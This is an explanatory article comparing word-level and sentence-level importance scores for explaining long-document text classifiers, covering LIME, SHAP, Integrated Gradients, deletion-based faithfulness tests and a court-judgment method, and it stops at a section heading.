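# Sentence-level and word-level explanations of long-document classifications

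## What does it mean to explain a document's classification with words or with sentences?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of several categories. For example, it might label a film review as positive or negative, assign a medical abstract to one of five conditions, or match a court judgment to the legal articles at issue. The neural networks now used for this produce a category and a probability but no reasons, so researchers have built methods to estimate which parts of the text led to the output. These methods usually produce a copy of the document with some words highlighted. The highlighted words are easy to take in on a short message but lie far apart in a long document. Since about 2020, some researchers have argued that whole sentences or longer passages make better evidence.

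### One review, two highlights

Take an invented negative film review of 20 sentences and 400 words, with 20 words in each sentence. A classifier gives the category "negative" a probability of 0.94. The writer praises the photography, recalls the lead actor's better films and complains about nearly everything else. Two of the sentences run:

> The lead actor, so gripping in his earlier work, delivers every line here as if reading a parking ticket aloud.

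> By the second hour the plot had become so dull that I was counting the exit signs above the doors.

Before classification, software splits the review into tokens, the words or pieces of words that are the smallest units of a language model's input. A common word is usually one token, while rarer strings are split into several. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a blood pressure reading, 68/40, which can become several tokens. To keep the arithmetic simple, each word of the invented review counts as one token.

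An explanation method gives each token an attribution, a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. For the class "negative", "dull" might score 0.09, "beautiful" −0.03, and "the" almost 0. The highlight is the text marked for the reader as the reason for the classification. Many papers call it a rationale, but *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of explanation datasets, uses "highlight" because "rationale" implies a humanlike intention.

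Both kinds of explanation need a limit on how much text to highlight. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) tested both on human readers, highlighting the highest-scoring units first until 10% of the tokens were marked. For the invented review, that limit is 40 words. Word-level highlighting might mark "dull", "gripping", "parking", "exit", "not" and 35 others, from perhaps fifteen different sentences. Sentence-level highlighting would mark exactly the two sentences quoted above. The highlighted words touch on almost every complaint in the review, but the reader has to guess why "gripping" counts against the film. The two sentences make that clear but leave out everything in the other eighteen.

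Granularity is the size of the unit that a method scores or highlights, which can be a word, a sentence, a passage or, in a conversation, a turn (one speaker's uninterrupted contribution). A contiguous span is an unbroken stretch of text, such as a sentence or a five-word phrase. Eight five-word phrases would use up the same 40 words. The unit scored can also differ from the unit displayed. The methods in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) score tokens, and the figures mark the top 10% of them, but the figure for a long film review shows only the sentence with the decisive phrase.

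### How the common methods score words

Much of the work on granularity uses LIME, SHAP or Integrated Gradients. LIME and the general form of SHAP rely on perturbation, which means removing or masking part of a text to see how the model's output changes. They don't need access to the classifier's internals.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. For the film review, LIME would make several thousand copies, each with a random selection of words removed, and run the classifier on every copy. It would then fit a linear model to the results, with one weight per word and more emphasis on copies closer to the original. The weights are the attributions, and LIME limits the number of words to keep the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy.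 The words that mattered included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which scores words using the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. If the words of a review are added one at a time to an empty text, each word changes the classifier's probability by an amount that depends on the words already there. For example, "not" may have little effect unless "funny" is already present. SHAP therefore averages each word's effect over all orders in which the words could be added. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the full review and the output for the empty one. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive scoring method meets three conditions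 at once: the scores account for the whole output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when its effect grows or stays the same. Calculating the scores exactly requires the classifier's output for every subset of the words, so in practice the software estimates them by sampling.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the network but doesn't delete any text. Each token enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers. The method starts from a blank baseline, which for text is a list of zeros, and moves towards the real embedding in small steps, usually between 20 and 300. At each step it measures the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in each number. It then averages each number's gradients and multiplies the result by that number's total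 change from the baseline. The resulting attributions again sum to the difference between the real output and the baseline output.

The token is the natural unit for Integrated Gradients, because tokens are what the network receives. For LIME and SHAP, using tokens or words is a convention. Lundberg and Lee's formula applies to whatever features the user defines. Ribeiro and colleagues used single words for text but patches of similar neighbouring pixels for photographs, since an explanation has to consist of parts that people can understand. In *text plot*, the SHAP software's worked example on film reviews, the user passes in the model's own tokenizer, so the software starts from tokens. However, it runs the model too few times to score every token of a long review separately, so one stretch of 82 tokens, spanning several sentences, gets a single score.

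*On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) called the unit of explanation an "often overlooked" setting. *Interpreto* (2025), a newer library for explaining language models, makes this setting explicit by offering token, word or sentence scores. Words are the default because fragments of words are hard to interpret. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports scores by sentence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that token scores ignore how words combine, and leaves open whether the right unit for large language models is a token, a span or a whole document.

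### Plausible highlights, faithful highlights and the deletion tests

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a human reader, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model used. A highlight on "Posting" and "Host" is a poor argument that somebody is an atheist, but it may accurately describe what that classifier used. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about convincing but unfaithful explanations. Software that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones will produce convincing text that isn't guaranteed to describe the model. Sentences carry a similar risk, since a complete and well-formed complaint from a negative review will look like a reason whether or not the classifier depended on it.

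Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers use deletion tests. The standard pair comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence. Write *m(x)* for the probability that the model gives its predicted category on the full text *x*, and *r* for the highlight. Then:

- Sufficiency = *m(x)* − *m(r)*. Does the highlight alone preserve the prediction? A value near zero means that it does, so low is good.
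- Comprehensiveness = *m(x)* − *m(x without r)*. Does removing the highlight lower the prediction? Here high is good.

Suppose the two quoted sentences alone give "negative" a probability of 0.90, while the other eighteen alone give 0.80. Sufficiency is 0.04, which is excellent, and comprehensiveness is 0.14, which is modest. These scores are compatible because a long review repeats its complaints, so two sentences can be enough for the verdict while plenty of other evidence remains. Wiegreffe and Marasović give a short example in which a review calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the writer will waste no more words on it. The second remark still reveals the verdict if the first phrase is deleted.

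Where a method produces continuous scores, DeYoung and colleagues apply both tests to the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. Their film-review results show that the more plausible of two methods can be the less faithful. Attention weights, numbers inside the network that govern how strongly it draws on each token, matched the human markings better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of ranking). LIME did better on comprehensiveness, scoring 0.187 against 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random scores.

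A known weakness of these tests, which Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out for images, is that an altered input may look like nothing in the training data, so the output may fall because the input is strange rather than because the missing part mattered. This affects word highlights more than sentence highlights, because 40 isolated words don't read as ordinary prose the way two complete sentences do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models. Researchers still use the tests. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) applied both tests to SHAP explanations for European Court of Human Rights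 judgments, where the median training document is 984 words long.

### Human-marked evidence since 2007

Deleting the evidence and checking the prediction is an older idea than these explanation methods, and it began as a way to train classifiers. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked people to mark the words and phrases in film reviews that showed why someone should see or avoid the film, but told them, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything." One of the researchers marked 1,800 reviews, averaging about 8.5 phrases in each. For training, they made extra copies of each review with a marked phrase deleted, and required the classifier to be less confident about those copies than about the original. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

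Two of their side results are relevant to highlighting. An ordinary classifier did worse when they removed the marked phrases from its training reviews, and worse still when they removed everything else, so the phrases held much of the evidence but not all of it. Annotators also disagreed about what a phrase meant. One marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as evidence for a positive verdict, and another marked part of the same passage as evidence for a negative one.

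Researchers in this area began using whole sentences partly for technical convenience. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, built a classifier that weights each sentence in a document separately, so they counted any sentence containing one of Zaidan's snippets as marked. Film-review sentences averaged about 21 tokens, so a marked phrase of two or three words could grow tenfold. They did not have to expand the marked text in their four medical datasets, because experts assessing clinical trials had already recorded whole sentences to support their judgments.

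Later datasets followed no common rule. Wiegreffe and Marasović list 24 collections of human highlights, with revised versions counted separately, and record what annotators could mark in each:

| Unit | Collections | Examples of the task |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 13 | Film reviews, personal attacks, clinical-trial findings |
| Sentences | 7 | Checking claims, reading comprehension |
| Paragraphs | 2 | Human rights cases, questions with long answers |
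| Phrases | 1 | Hate speech |
| Words | 1 | Writing style |

Whether an explanation uses words or sentences depends mostly on the task. This complicates any comparison, because a method that selects sentences will agree better with people who were told to mark sentences. DeYoung and colleagues faced this problem in *ERASER*, whose seven datasets range in average document length from 16 to 4,761 tokens. They found no single off-the-shelf model that suited all seven.

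### Four claims for sentences

In 2021, Zafar and colleagues made the fullest early case for explaining classifications with sentences. Their case was for classifiers built on language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. It rests on four claims, each of which could turn out to be false.

Sentences keep context that single words lack. Rychener and colleagues show a negative review in which word scores and sentence scores both highlight "worst", but only the sentence shows that the writer was describing the villain, not the screenplay. They concede that single words are easier to grasp at a glance.

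Highlighted sentences are easier to read than highlighted words. Zafar and colleagues argue that scattered words interrupt the reader and that many of them repeat one another. But a highlighted sentence also includes words that carry no evidence, such as "by the second hour". Only an experiment with readers can decide which kind of highlight is more helpful, and it needs a control group that sees the text without highlights. Zaidan's annotators classified between 92% and 97% of film reviews correctly just by reading them, so highlights may not be able to improve accuracy much.

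Sentence scores are steadier than word scores. SHAP samples at random, so two runs on the same review can rank its words differently. Two classifiers with the same design and predictions can also yield different rankings. Using sentences should reduce both kinds of variation, though some of the reduction may come simply from having fewer possible selections. There are 190 ways to choose two sentences out of 20, and vastly more ways to choose 40 words out of 400.

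Perturbation methods, which run the classifier on subsets of the text, need less computation with sentences than with words. Twenty sentences have about a million possible subsets, while 400 words have a 121-digit number of subsets. A thousand runs of the classifier would cover roughly a thousandth of the sentence subsets and effectively none of the word subsets. Integrated Gradients takes the same number of steps through the network whether the user reads its scores by word or adds them up by sentence, so using sentences doesn't reduce its computation.

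## How is a whole sentence given an importance score?

LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients usually score tokens, so a developer who wants to highlight sentences needs a way to score them. Zafar and colleagues describe two methods. The indirect method scores every token and adds up the scores within each sentence. The direct method removes whole sentences from the document in many combinations, runs the classifier on what is left and works out each sentence's contribution from the outputs. The two methods can rank sentences differently even with the same classifier and document.

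### The Shapley value of a word and of a sentence

The Shapley formula gives SHAP's average over all orders without listing them, and it works for any kind of unit. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, write it out for single features of an input and then for groups of features. A sentence is a group of this kind, with its words as the features. For a unit *i*, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

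- φᵢ is the Shapley value of unit *i*, which can be a word or a sentence.
- *n* is the number of units in the document. The invented film review has 400 words or 20 sentences.
- *S* is a selection of units that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of units in it. The sign Σ means that the calculation covers every such selection, including the empty one, and adds up the results.
- *v(S)* is the classifier's output when only the units in *S* are present, so *v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)* is the change in output when *i* joins them.
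- The first bracket is a weight. An exclamation mark means a factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1). Out of all *n*! orders in which the units could join the text, the weight is the share in which exactly the units in *S* come before *i*.

Calculating *v(S)* requires deciding how to treat missing text. Zafar and colleagues replaced each missing token with the classifier's token for unknown words. Jullum and colleagues instead average the output over plausible values of the missing features, given the rest of the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this choice as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based methods, and the choice affects sentences as much as words.

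Another invented review includes the sentences "I expected a masterpiece" (A) and "I was wrong" (B). Suppose the score for "negative" rises by 0.6 only if "expected", "masterpiece" and "wrong" are all present, and no other word has any effect. A contains the first two of these words and B contains the third.

Adding the word "wrong" changes the score only when the selection already contains "expected" and "masterpiece". That selection has a weight of 2! × 0! ÷ 3!, or one third, so the Shapley value of "wrong" is a third of 0.6, or 0.2. The same calculation gives 0.2 for each of the other two words. The indirect route adds up the word values in each sentence, which gives 0.4 for sentence A and 0.2 for sentence B.

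For the direct route, *n* is 2. Sentence A changes the output only if B is already there, and the weight of that case is 1! × 0! ÷ 2!, or one half. Sentence A therefore scores 0.3, and so does B. Both routes distribute the full 0.6, but the indirect route divides it equally among the words involved and the direct route among the sentences.

The gap widens when the words are split more unevenly between the sentences. If the effect needed nine words from A and one from B, the indirect route would give A 0.54 and B 0.06, while the direct route would still give each 0.3. The gap disappears if each sentence supplies the same number of words, so the two routes agree on a single pair such as "expected" in one sentence and "wrong" in the next. The routes can also rank the sentences differently. If "wrong" adds a further 0.05 by itself in the three-word example, the indirect route puts A ahead by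 0.40 to 0.25, and the direct route puts B ahead by 0.35 to 0.30.

Jullum and colleagues prefer the direct calculation because it keeps the properties of the Shapley value at the level of the group, including the rule that groups with equal contributions get equal scores. Adding up the scores of individual features generally breaks that rule. In the example, removing either sentence destroys the whole effect, yet A scores twice as much as B. They see no reason to use the summed version, which also takes longer to compute. However, summed scores are practical if an interface lets the reader switch between word and sentence highlights. The two views are always consistent because each sentence's score is the total of its word scores.

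Jullum and colleagues also proved that the routes agree if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. They note that real applications rarely meet either condition. A long film review meets neither, because a classifier like BERT combines words from different sentences and the sentences are all about the same film. With a fixed replacement token, such as the one Zafar and colleagues used, independence no longer matters, but interactions between words in different sentences can still make the routes disagree.

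### The two routes in practice

The SHAP software estimates the scores by fitting a linear model, with one weight per unit, to the outputs for a sample of selections. Zafar and colleagues allowed 2,048 runs plus two more for every unit. For the invented film review, the indirect route would therefore use 2,848 runs to estimate 400 word scores, or about seven runs per score. The direct route would use 2,088 runs to estimate 20 sentence scores, or about 104 per score. Errors in the word scores carry over to the sentence scores in the indirect route, although some may average out within a sentence.

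They compared the two routes with a deletion test that they call infidelity. They removed sentences one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, until the predicted category changed, and recorded the percentage of the text removed. A low percentage means that the top-ranked sentences mattered to the classifier. On film reviews classified by BERT, 61% of the text had to be removed with the direct route and 68% with the indirect route. The direct route did better in all twelve combinations of three datasets and four classifiers, by between 4 and 17 percentage points. The largest gaps were on Wikipedia articles, which averaged 117 sentences, compared with ten for the film reviews.

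The result is consistent, but the test somewhat favours the direct route because it deletes whole sentences, which is also how the direct route calculates its scores. Even the direct ranking required removing at least half of the text on average before the category changed. One reason may be that long documents repeat their evidence.

### Why token scores have to add up to the output

The indirect route makes sense only if every token score is a share of the same total. Suppose the classifier gives the film review a probability of 0.94 for "negative" and gives a blank text 0.50. SHAP and Integrated Gradients divide the difference, 0.44, among the tokens, a property called completeness. If the tokens in one sentence sum to 0.11, that sentence accounts for a quarter of the difference. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores divide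 up the output itself. This isn't always possible with two categories whose probabilities sum to one, because a blank text must get at least 0.50 for one of them.

Most gradient methods lack this property. A plain gradient measures only how the output responds to small changes around the current input. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives the variable no credit, even though it caused the entire change in output. A very confident classifier can behave similarly. Every token in a strongly negative review might have a gradient close to zero because one more negative word would make no difference, and adding up the gradients in a twenty-token sentence would still give a score close to zero.

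Integrated Gradients avoids this because it also collects the gradients between the baseline and the real input, which add up to the total rise by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Zafar and colleagues name one other gradient-based method whose scores can be summed, Layerwise Relevance Propagation. It passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs to each layer until it reaches the tokens. Sundararajan and colleagues object that this method can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, so its sentence totals may partly reflect how the network was built.

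Completeness fixes the total of the importance scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs. With baselines of 0 and actual inputs of 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1 because it limits the output, while the Shapley method gives each input 0.5. If those inputs were words in different sentences, Integrated Gradients would highlight only one sentence, while the Shapley method would score the two equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

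Sentences can also be scored directly with LIME, as Zafar and colleagues note, but not with Integrated Gradients, which doesn't delete text. Users of gradient methods therefore still have to decide how to combine token scores into a sentence score.

### Sums, means and maxima

Summing the word scores is the obvious choice for methods with completeness, but other rules are also used. The table applies three rules to four invented sentences.

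| Sentence | Length | Token scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, mildly negative | 30 words | 0.01 each | **0.30** | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One decisive word | 20 words | one of 0.20, the rest 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Short complaint | 5 words | 0.03 each | 0.15 | **0.03** | 0.03 |
| Praise and blame together | 10 words | +0.40, −0.40, the rest 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.40** |

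Summing word scores favours long sentences, because thirty small contributions can outweigh one large one. This can be legitimate, since a long sentence may have contributed more to the classification. It is less helpful when the amount of highlighted text is limited. A 30-word sentence uses most of a 40-word limit, and several shorter sentences with a higher combined score might have fit in the same space.

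Mean scores correct for sentence length and suit a word limit better, because they measure the contribution per highlighted word. They also weaken the effect of a decisive word when the rest of the sentence is neutral. The second sentence in the table contains the strongest purely negative signal of the four, but its nineteen neutral words lower its mean to that of the long, mild sentence. With means, the sentence scores also no longer add up to the change in the classifier's output.

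Taking the maximum token score identifies the decisive word but ignores the rest of the sentence. It can't distinguish a sentence with one strong complaint from one with four, and it depends heavily on the accuracy of a single token score. In the last row of the table, it also ignores the −0.40.

That last sentence might read, "The photography is gorgeous but the script is abysmal." If "abysmal" pushes the classifier towards "negative" by 0.40 and "gorgeous" pushes it away by the same amount, the sum is zero, the same as for "I saw it on a Tuesday". A reader who sees only the highest-scoring sentences would not learn that the classifier responded strongly to both halves. Adding absolute values would give 0.80, which shows that the sentence was influential but not in which direction. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately would show both, but would make the display more complicated.

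Cancellation can occur with the direct route as well as the indirect one. If the two effects offset each other whatever else is in the review, removing the whole sentence leaves the output unchanged, so the direct route also gives zero. Zero correctly measures the sentence's net effect, and is misleading only if the reader takes it to mean that the classifier did not use the sentence.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (December 2025) traces how each sentence that a language model generates depends on the prompt and on the sentences generated before it. For each pair of sentences, the method averages the scores for every token in the earlier sentence against every token in the later one. If the earlier sentence has 20 tokens and the later one has 15, the method averages 300 scores. It then sets negative averages to zero and rescales the rest so that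 the influences on each generated sentence sum to one. For perturbation scores, the researchers removed whole sentences instead of averaging token scores, because this was more efficient.

The researchers gave cancellation as one reason for discarding negative scores. Their method passes influence along chains of sentences, and a negative number early in a chain can flip the sign of everything after it. They tested this choice on 100 multi-step questions, using a deletion measure on which lower is better. With perturbation scores and the 8-billion-parameter version of the Qwen 3 language model, raw scores gave 0.214, setting negative scores to zero gave 0.212, and also rescaling the scores gave 0.186. The corresponding results for a larger version of the model were 0.180, 0.183 and 0.139. Discarding negative scores therefore made little difference by itself, and nearly all of the benefit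 came from rescaling. The method also averages the scores within a sentence before it removes negative values, so +0.40 and −0.40 in the same sentence would already have cancelled out.

The choice of rule affects word highlights too, because the tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces. For their experiments with readers, Zafar and colleagues merged these pieces into whole words and gave each word the average of its pieces' scores. Their example is "ailments", which BERT's tokenizer splits into three. If each piece scored 0.06, the word would score 0.06 under their rule and 0.18 under a sum. They summed token scores to score sentences in the indirect route but averaged them to score words, which makes long or unusual words less likely to be highlighted than summing would. The same problem arises in conversations, where a turn can contain several sentences.

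### Removing passages, then sentences, from court judgments

Many classifiers also can't process a very long document all at once. *Explanation Extraction from Hierarchical Classification Frameworks for Long Legal Documents* (Prasad, Dkaki and Boughanem, 2024) uses judgments of the Supreme Court of India that average 3,716 words, with the longest at 23,792. The task is to predict whether the court accepted or rejected the case, using the text without the final decision.

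The classifiers work in two stages. In the first, a language model converts each 512-token chunk of the judgment into a single embedding. In the second, a smaller network takes the embeddings in order and produces one probability for the whole case. During first-stage training, every chunk is labeled with the outcome of the case, so the language model can also predict the outcome from a single chunk.

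The explanation method, which Prasad and colleagues call Ob-HEx, follows the same two stages. It needs no training of its own.

1. Run the classifier on the full judgment and round the result to a category. A probability of 0.7, for instance, becomes "accepted".
2. Replace one chunk's embedding with zeros and run the second network again. Measure the loss, a number that grows as the new probability moves away from the category in step 1. Repeat this for every chunk.
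3. Rescale the chunk scores so that the least important chunk gets 0.01 and the most important gets 1.01.
4. Within each chunk, mask one sentence at a time and run the language model on the rest of the chunk. Record how much the loss rises compared with the intact chunk.
5. Multiply each sentence's result by the score of its chunk, and rescale again.
6. Rank all the sentences in the judgment, keep the top 10% or 15%, and put them back in their original order.

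Suppose the model gives "accepted" a probability of 0.80 based on one chunk alone, and masking a sentence in that chunk lowers this to 0.60. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it rises from 0.22 to 0.51, an increase of 0.29. In the most important chunk of the judgment, the sentence would have a weighted score of about 0.29. In a chunk whose own score is 0.51, it would have only 0.15.

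The weighting is the main idea of the method, and it works only if the rescaling in step 5 uses the highest and lowest results in the whole judgment. If the rescaling used the highest and lowest results within each chunk, the chunk's score would multiply every term and cancel out, giving the best sentence of an unimportant chunk the same score as the best sentence of an important one. The published pseudocode places the rescaling inside the loop over chunks, so it is unclear which range the method uses.

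Ob-HEx removes sentences directly, but it doesn't calculate Shapley values. It removes one unit at a time and leaves the rest of the chunk in place, so it needs only one run per chunk or sentence. The resulting scores are not shares of a total. In the masterpiece example, removing either sentence takes away the full 0.6, so each would score 0.6, which adds up to 1.2. If either sentence were enough for the verdict by itself, removing one would change nothing and both would score zero, whereas their Shapley values would be 0.3 each. This is a weakness for court judgments if they state the same ground more than once. Step 4 also misses any effect that depends on a passage elsewhere in the judgment, because it tests each sentence only within its own chunk.

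### Agreement with legal experts

Prasad and colleagues tested Ob-HEx on part of the Indian Legal Documents Corpus (ILDC), which Malik and colleagues published in 2021. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) describes the corpus as still the standard benchmark for Indian legal language processing. For 56 of its judgments, five legal experts each marked the passages most relevant to the decision and ranked them from 1 to 10, with 1 as the most relevant. Passages ranked 1 averaged 306 words per judgment, and those ranked 1 to 3 came to nearly 1,200. *Vichara* (2026), a newer system that predicts and explains appeal decisions, uses the same 56 cases for evaluation, along with a collection of 3,044 cases.

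The baseline was Malik and colleagues' method for the same kind of classifier. It also scores the text in two stages, but discards every chunk that doesn't support the predicted outcome and keeps roughly the top 40% of sentences from the rest. Prasad and colleagues compared both methods with the experts at three lengths. The table gives averages over the five experts for a classifier built on the language model XLNet, with the baseline first and Ob-HEx second. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Jaccard similarity measures the words in common as a share of all the words in either text. All three run from 0 to 100.

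| Comparison | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full selections against ranks 1 to 3 | 44.7 → 47.0 | 40.6 → 44.6 | 31.2 → 33.1 |
| Top 512 words against ranks 1 to 3 | 40.0 → 40.6 | 35.8 → 38.2 | 27.0 → 27.6 |
| Top 256 words against rank 1 | 29.8 → 32.9 | 24.2 → 29.1 | 18.8 → 21.6 |

The gains range from 0.6 to 4.9 points. The largest gains are in the shortest selections, where the order of the ranking matters most, and part of the improvement there may come from the weighting by chunk. At 512 words, the ROUGE-1 advantage nearly disappears, and the baseline did better for two of the five experts. Agreement with the experts was limited under either method. A Jaccard similarity of 33 means two thirds of the combined vocabulary appeared in only one of the two texts.

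Prasad and colleagues did not run a significance test because, they say, their method gives the same answer every time. They suggest treating each expert as a separate test set. But all five experts marked the same 56 judgments, so the five test sets are not independent, and the researchers could have run a paired comparison across the judgments. They also did not ask lawyers whether the sentences that only Ob-HEx selected were useful.

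Overlap with experts also measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Prasad and colleagues applied Ob-HEx to a second classifier, built on the language model LEGAL-BERT, which predicts the outcomes more accurately than the XLNet one. The sentences Ob-HEx selected for it overlapped less with the experts' choices, with an average ROUGE-1 of 43.6 at full length, compared with 47.0 for XLNet and 44.7 for the baseline. They attribute this to training. The LEGAL-BERT classifier had learned from all parts of the judgments and the XLNet one only from the last parts, so the two use different passages, including some that help the prediction but that a lawyer wouldn't cite. Without a deletion test on the selected sentences, the scores can't show whether Ob-HEx describes either classifier accurately.

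## Are sentence scores more reliable than word scores?

An importance score is reliable if it describes the classifier accurately and changes little when the calculation is repeated. When LIME and SHAP delete words, their scores can be inaccurate and vary between runs, because the deletions damage the text and there are far too many possible deletions to try. Deleting whole sentences should reduce both problems. Two research groups tested this between 2020 and 2022 on classifiers built from BERT and related models, and most of the direct evidence still comes from their work.

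### Deleted words leave damaged text

Perturbation methods share a weakness with the deletion tests: the altered text may be unlike anything in the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution. Rychener and colleagues (2020, revised 2022) imagine a classifier that judges the sentiment of every natural text correctly but gives the opposite answer whenever a text has no verb. Deleting "was" from "The food was nice" would flip the output to negative, so a perturbation method would score "was" as strongly positive.

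The researchers measured the damage in two experiments. In one, they took 10,000 Wikipedia snippets and made two altered copies of each, one missing a random sentence and the other missing the same number of words from random places. They used BERT to convert every version into an embedding, then calculated the Wasserstein distance between the altered and original embeddings, which is the smallest average distance that one set of points must move to reproduce the other. The distance was 8.6 after word removal and 4.1 after sentence removal. This scale has no threshold for harm, so the result shows only that removing scattered words moved the embeddings about twice as far as removing a sentence.

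In the other experiment, they trained a simple program to tell unaltered texts from texts missing either five words or one sentence, using only the embeddings. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the program's accuracy for four language models, as a range over Wikipedia snippets, newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews.

| Language model | Five words removed | One sentence removed |
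|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79–81% | 57–59% |
| DistilBERT | 78–79% | 56–57% |
| ELECTRA | 91–92% | 60–61% |
| RoBERTa | 86–87% | 70–76% |

Sentences in the Wikipedia snippets averaged about 27 words, so removing one took out roughly five times as much text as removing five words, yet it was harder for the program to detect. RoBERTa was the exception, since the program could still detect a missing sentence from its embeddings in at least 70% of cases. Rychener and colleagues leave the reason to later work.

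Both experiments removed only one sentence at a time. SHAP also tries selections that keep only one or two sentences, which may be much more unusual inputs for a classifier. The deletion method also matters. Zafar and colleagues replace each deleted token with an unknown-word token, so a missing 20-token sentence becomes a row of 20 identical placeholders, which is also unlike ordinary prose.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that explanations based on damaged text are misleading in principle. Suppose a developer trains BERT to rate single words as positive or negative, and an explanation method replaces each word with a mask token to see how the output changes. Because the mask token never appeared in the training data, the classifier's output for it depends largely on random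 starting values and the developer's technical choices, and so does every score calculated from that output. The scores are misleading because people expect them to reflect what the classifier learned from data.

Their remedy, which doesn't involve sentences, is to add a second copy of each text to the training data, with the same label but most of its tokens removed at random. Classifiers trained this way were up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate on damaged text, and lost an average of 0.7 points on normal text. In the deletion tests on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52 points to 36. This suggests that part of the drop in ordinary classifiers' confidence had come from the damage to the text rather than the missing evidence. But only someone who can retrain the classifier can use this remedy, and the explanations then describe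 the retrained version.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* that prompts with masked sentences can also be out-of-distribution. Their method estimates which sentences of a prompt influenced a given sentence of the reply. To counter the problem, they can periodically run the language model on masked prompts and update their scoring model with the new replies, though they found this step optional on standard benchmarks.

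### More deletions than anyone can try

The Wikipedia snippets that Rychener and colleagues used average 137.7 words in 5.1 sentences. A snippet of that length has about 2^137.7 (2.8 × 10^41) possible selections of words and about 2^5.1 (34) possible selections of sentences.

These numbers exaggerate the difficulty, because LIME doesn't need to test every selection. For 138 words, its linear model has 138 weights and a constant, so LIME needs at least 139 runs to determine them without further assumptions. For five sentences, it needs at least six. Fewer runs can be enough if most of the text has no effect. *ContextCite* (2024) relies on this to explain answers that a language model generates from a source text. It removes parts of the source and fits a linear model, assuming that only a few parts matter. In tests with the language model Llama-3-8B on news articles and encyclopedia questions,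 a small number of removals was enough to fit the linear model well.

To be reliable in practice, word scores must stabilize within a feasible number of runs. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, using 500 Yelp reviews and a BERT classifier. They calculated SHAP scores five times for each review, changing only the random seed, which determines the selections the software tries.

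| Classifier runs per explanation | Top five words shared by two explanations | Rank correlation | Time per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.1 | 0.16 | 3 seconds |
| 2,000 | 2.5 | 0.37 | 33 seconds |
| 8,000 | 3.7 | 0.63 | 123 seconds |

With 200 runs, a common setting, two explanations of the same decision by the same classifier shared about one of their five most important words. Rankings were less stable for longer texts, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. To make word scores more stable, Yang and colleagues calculate careful scores for about 5,000 texts and train a second network to predict such scores directly. This network takes less than 50 milliseconds per text and always gives the same scores for the same text, but each classifier needs its own training set.

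Scoring sentences instead of words reduces the sampling problem most on short documents. The average Wikipedia article in Zafar and colleagues' experiments has 117 sentences, which allows about 1.7 × 10^35 selections of sentences. Only a negligible share of these can be tested, and fitting a linear model means estimating 118 numbers (one per sentence plus an intercept), compared with six for a five-sentence document.

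### GUTEK and a benchmark made from questions

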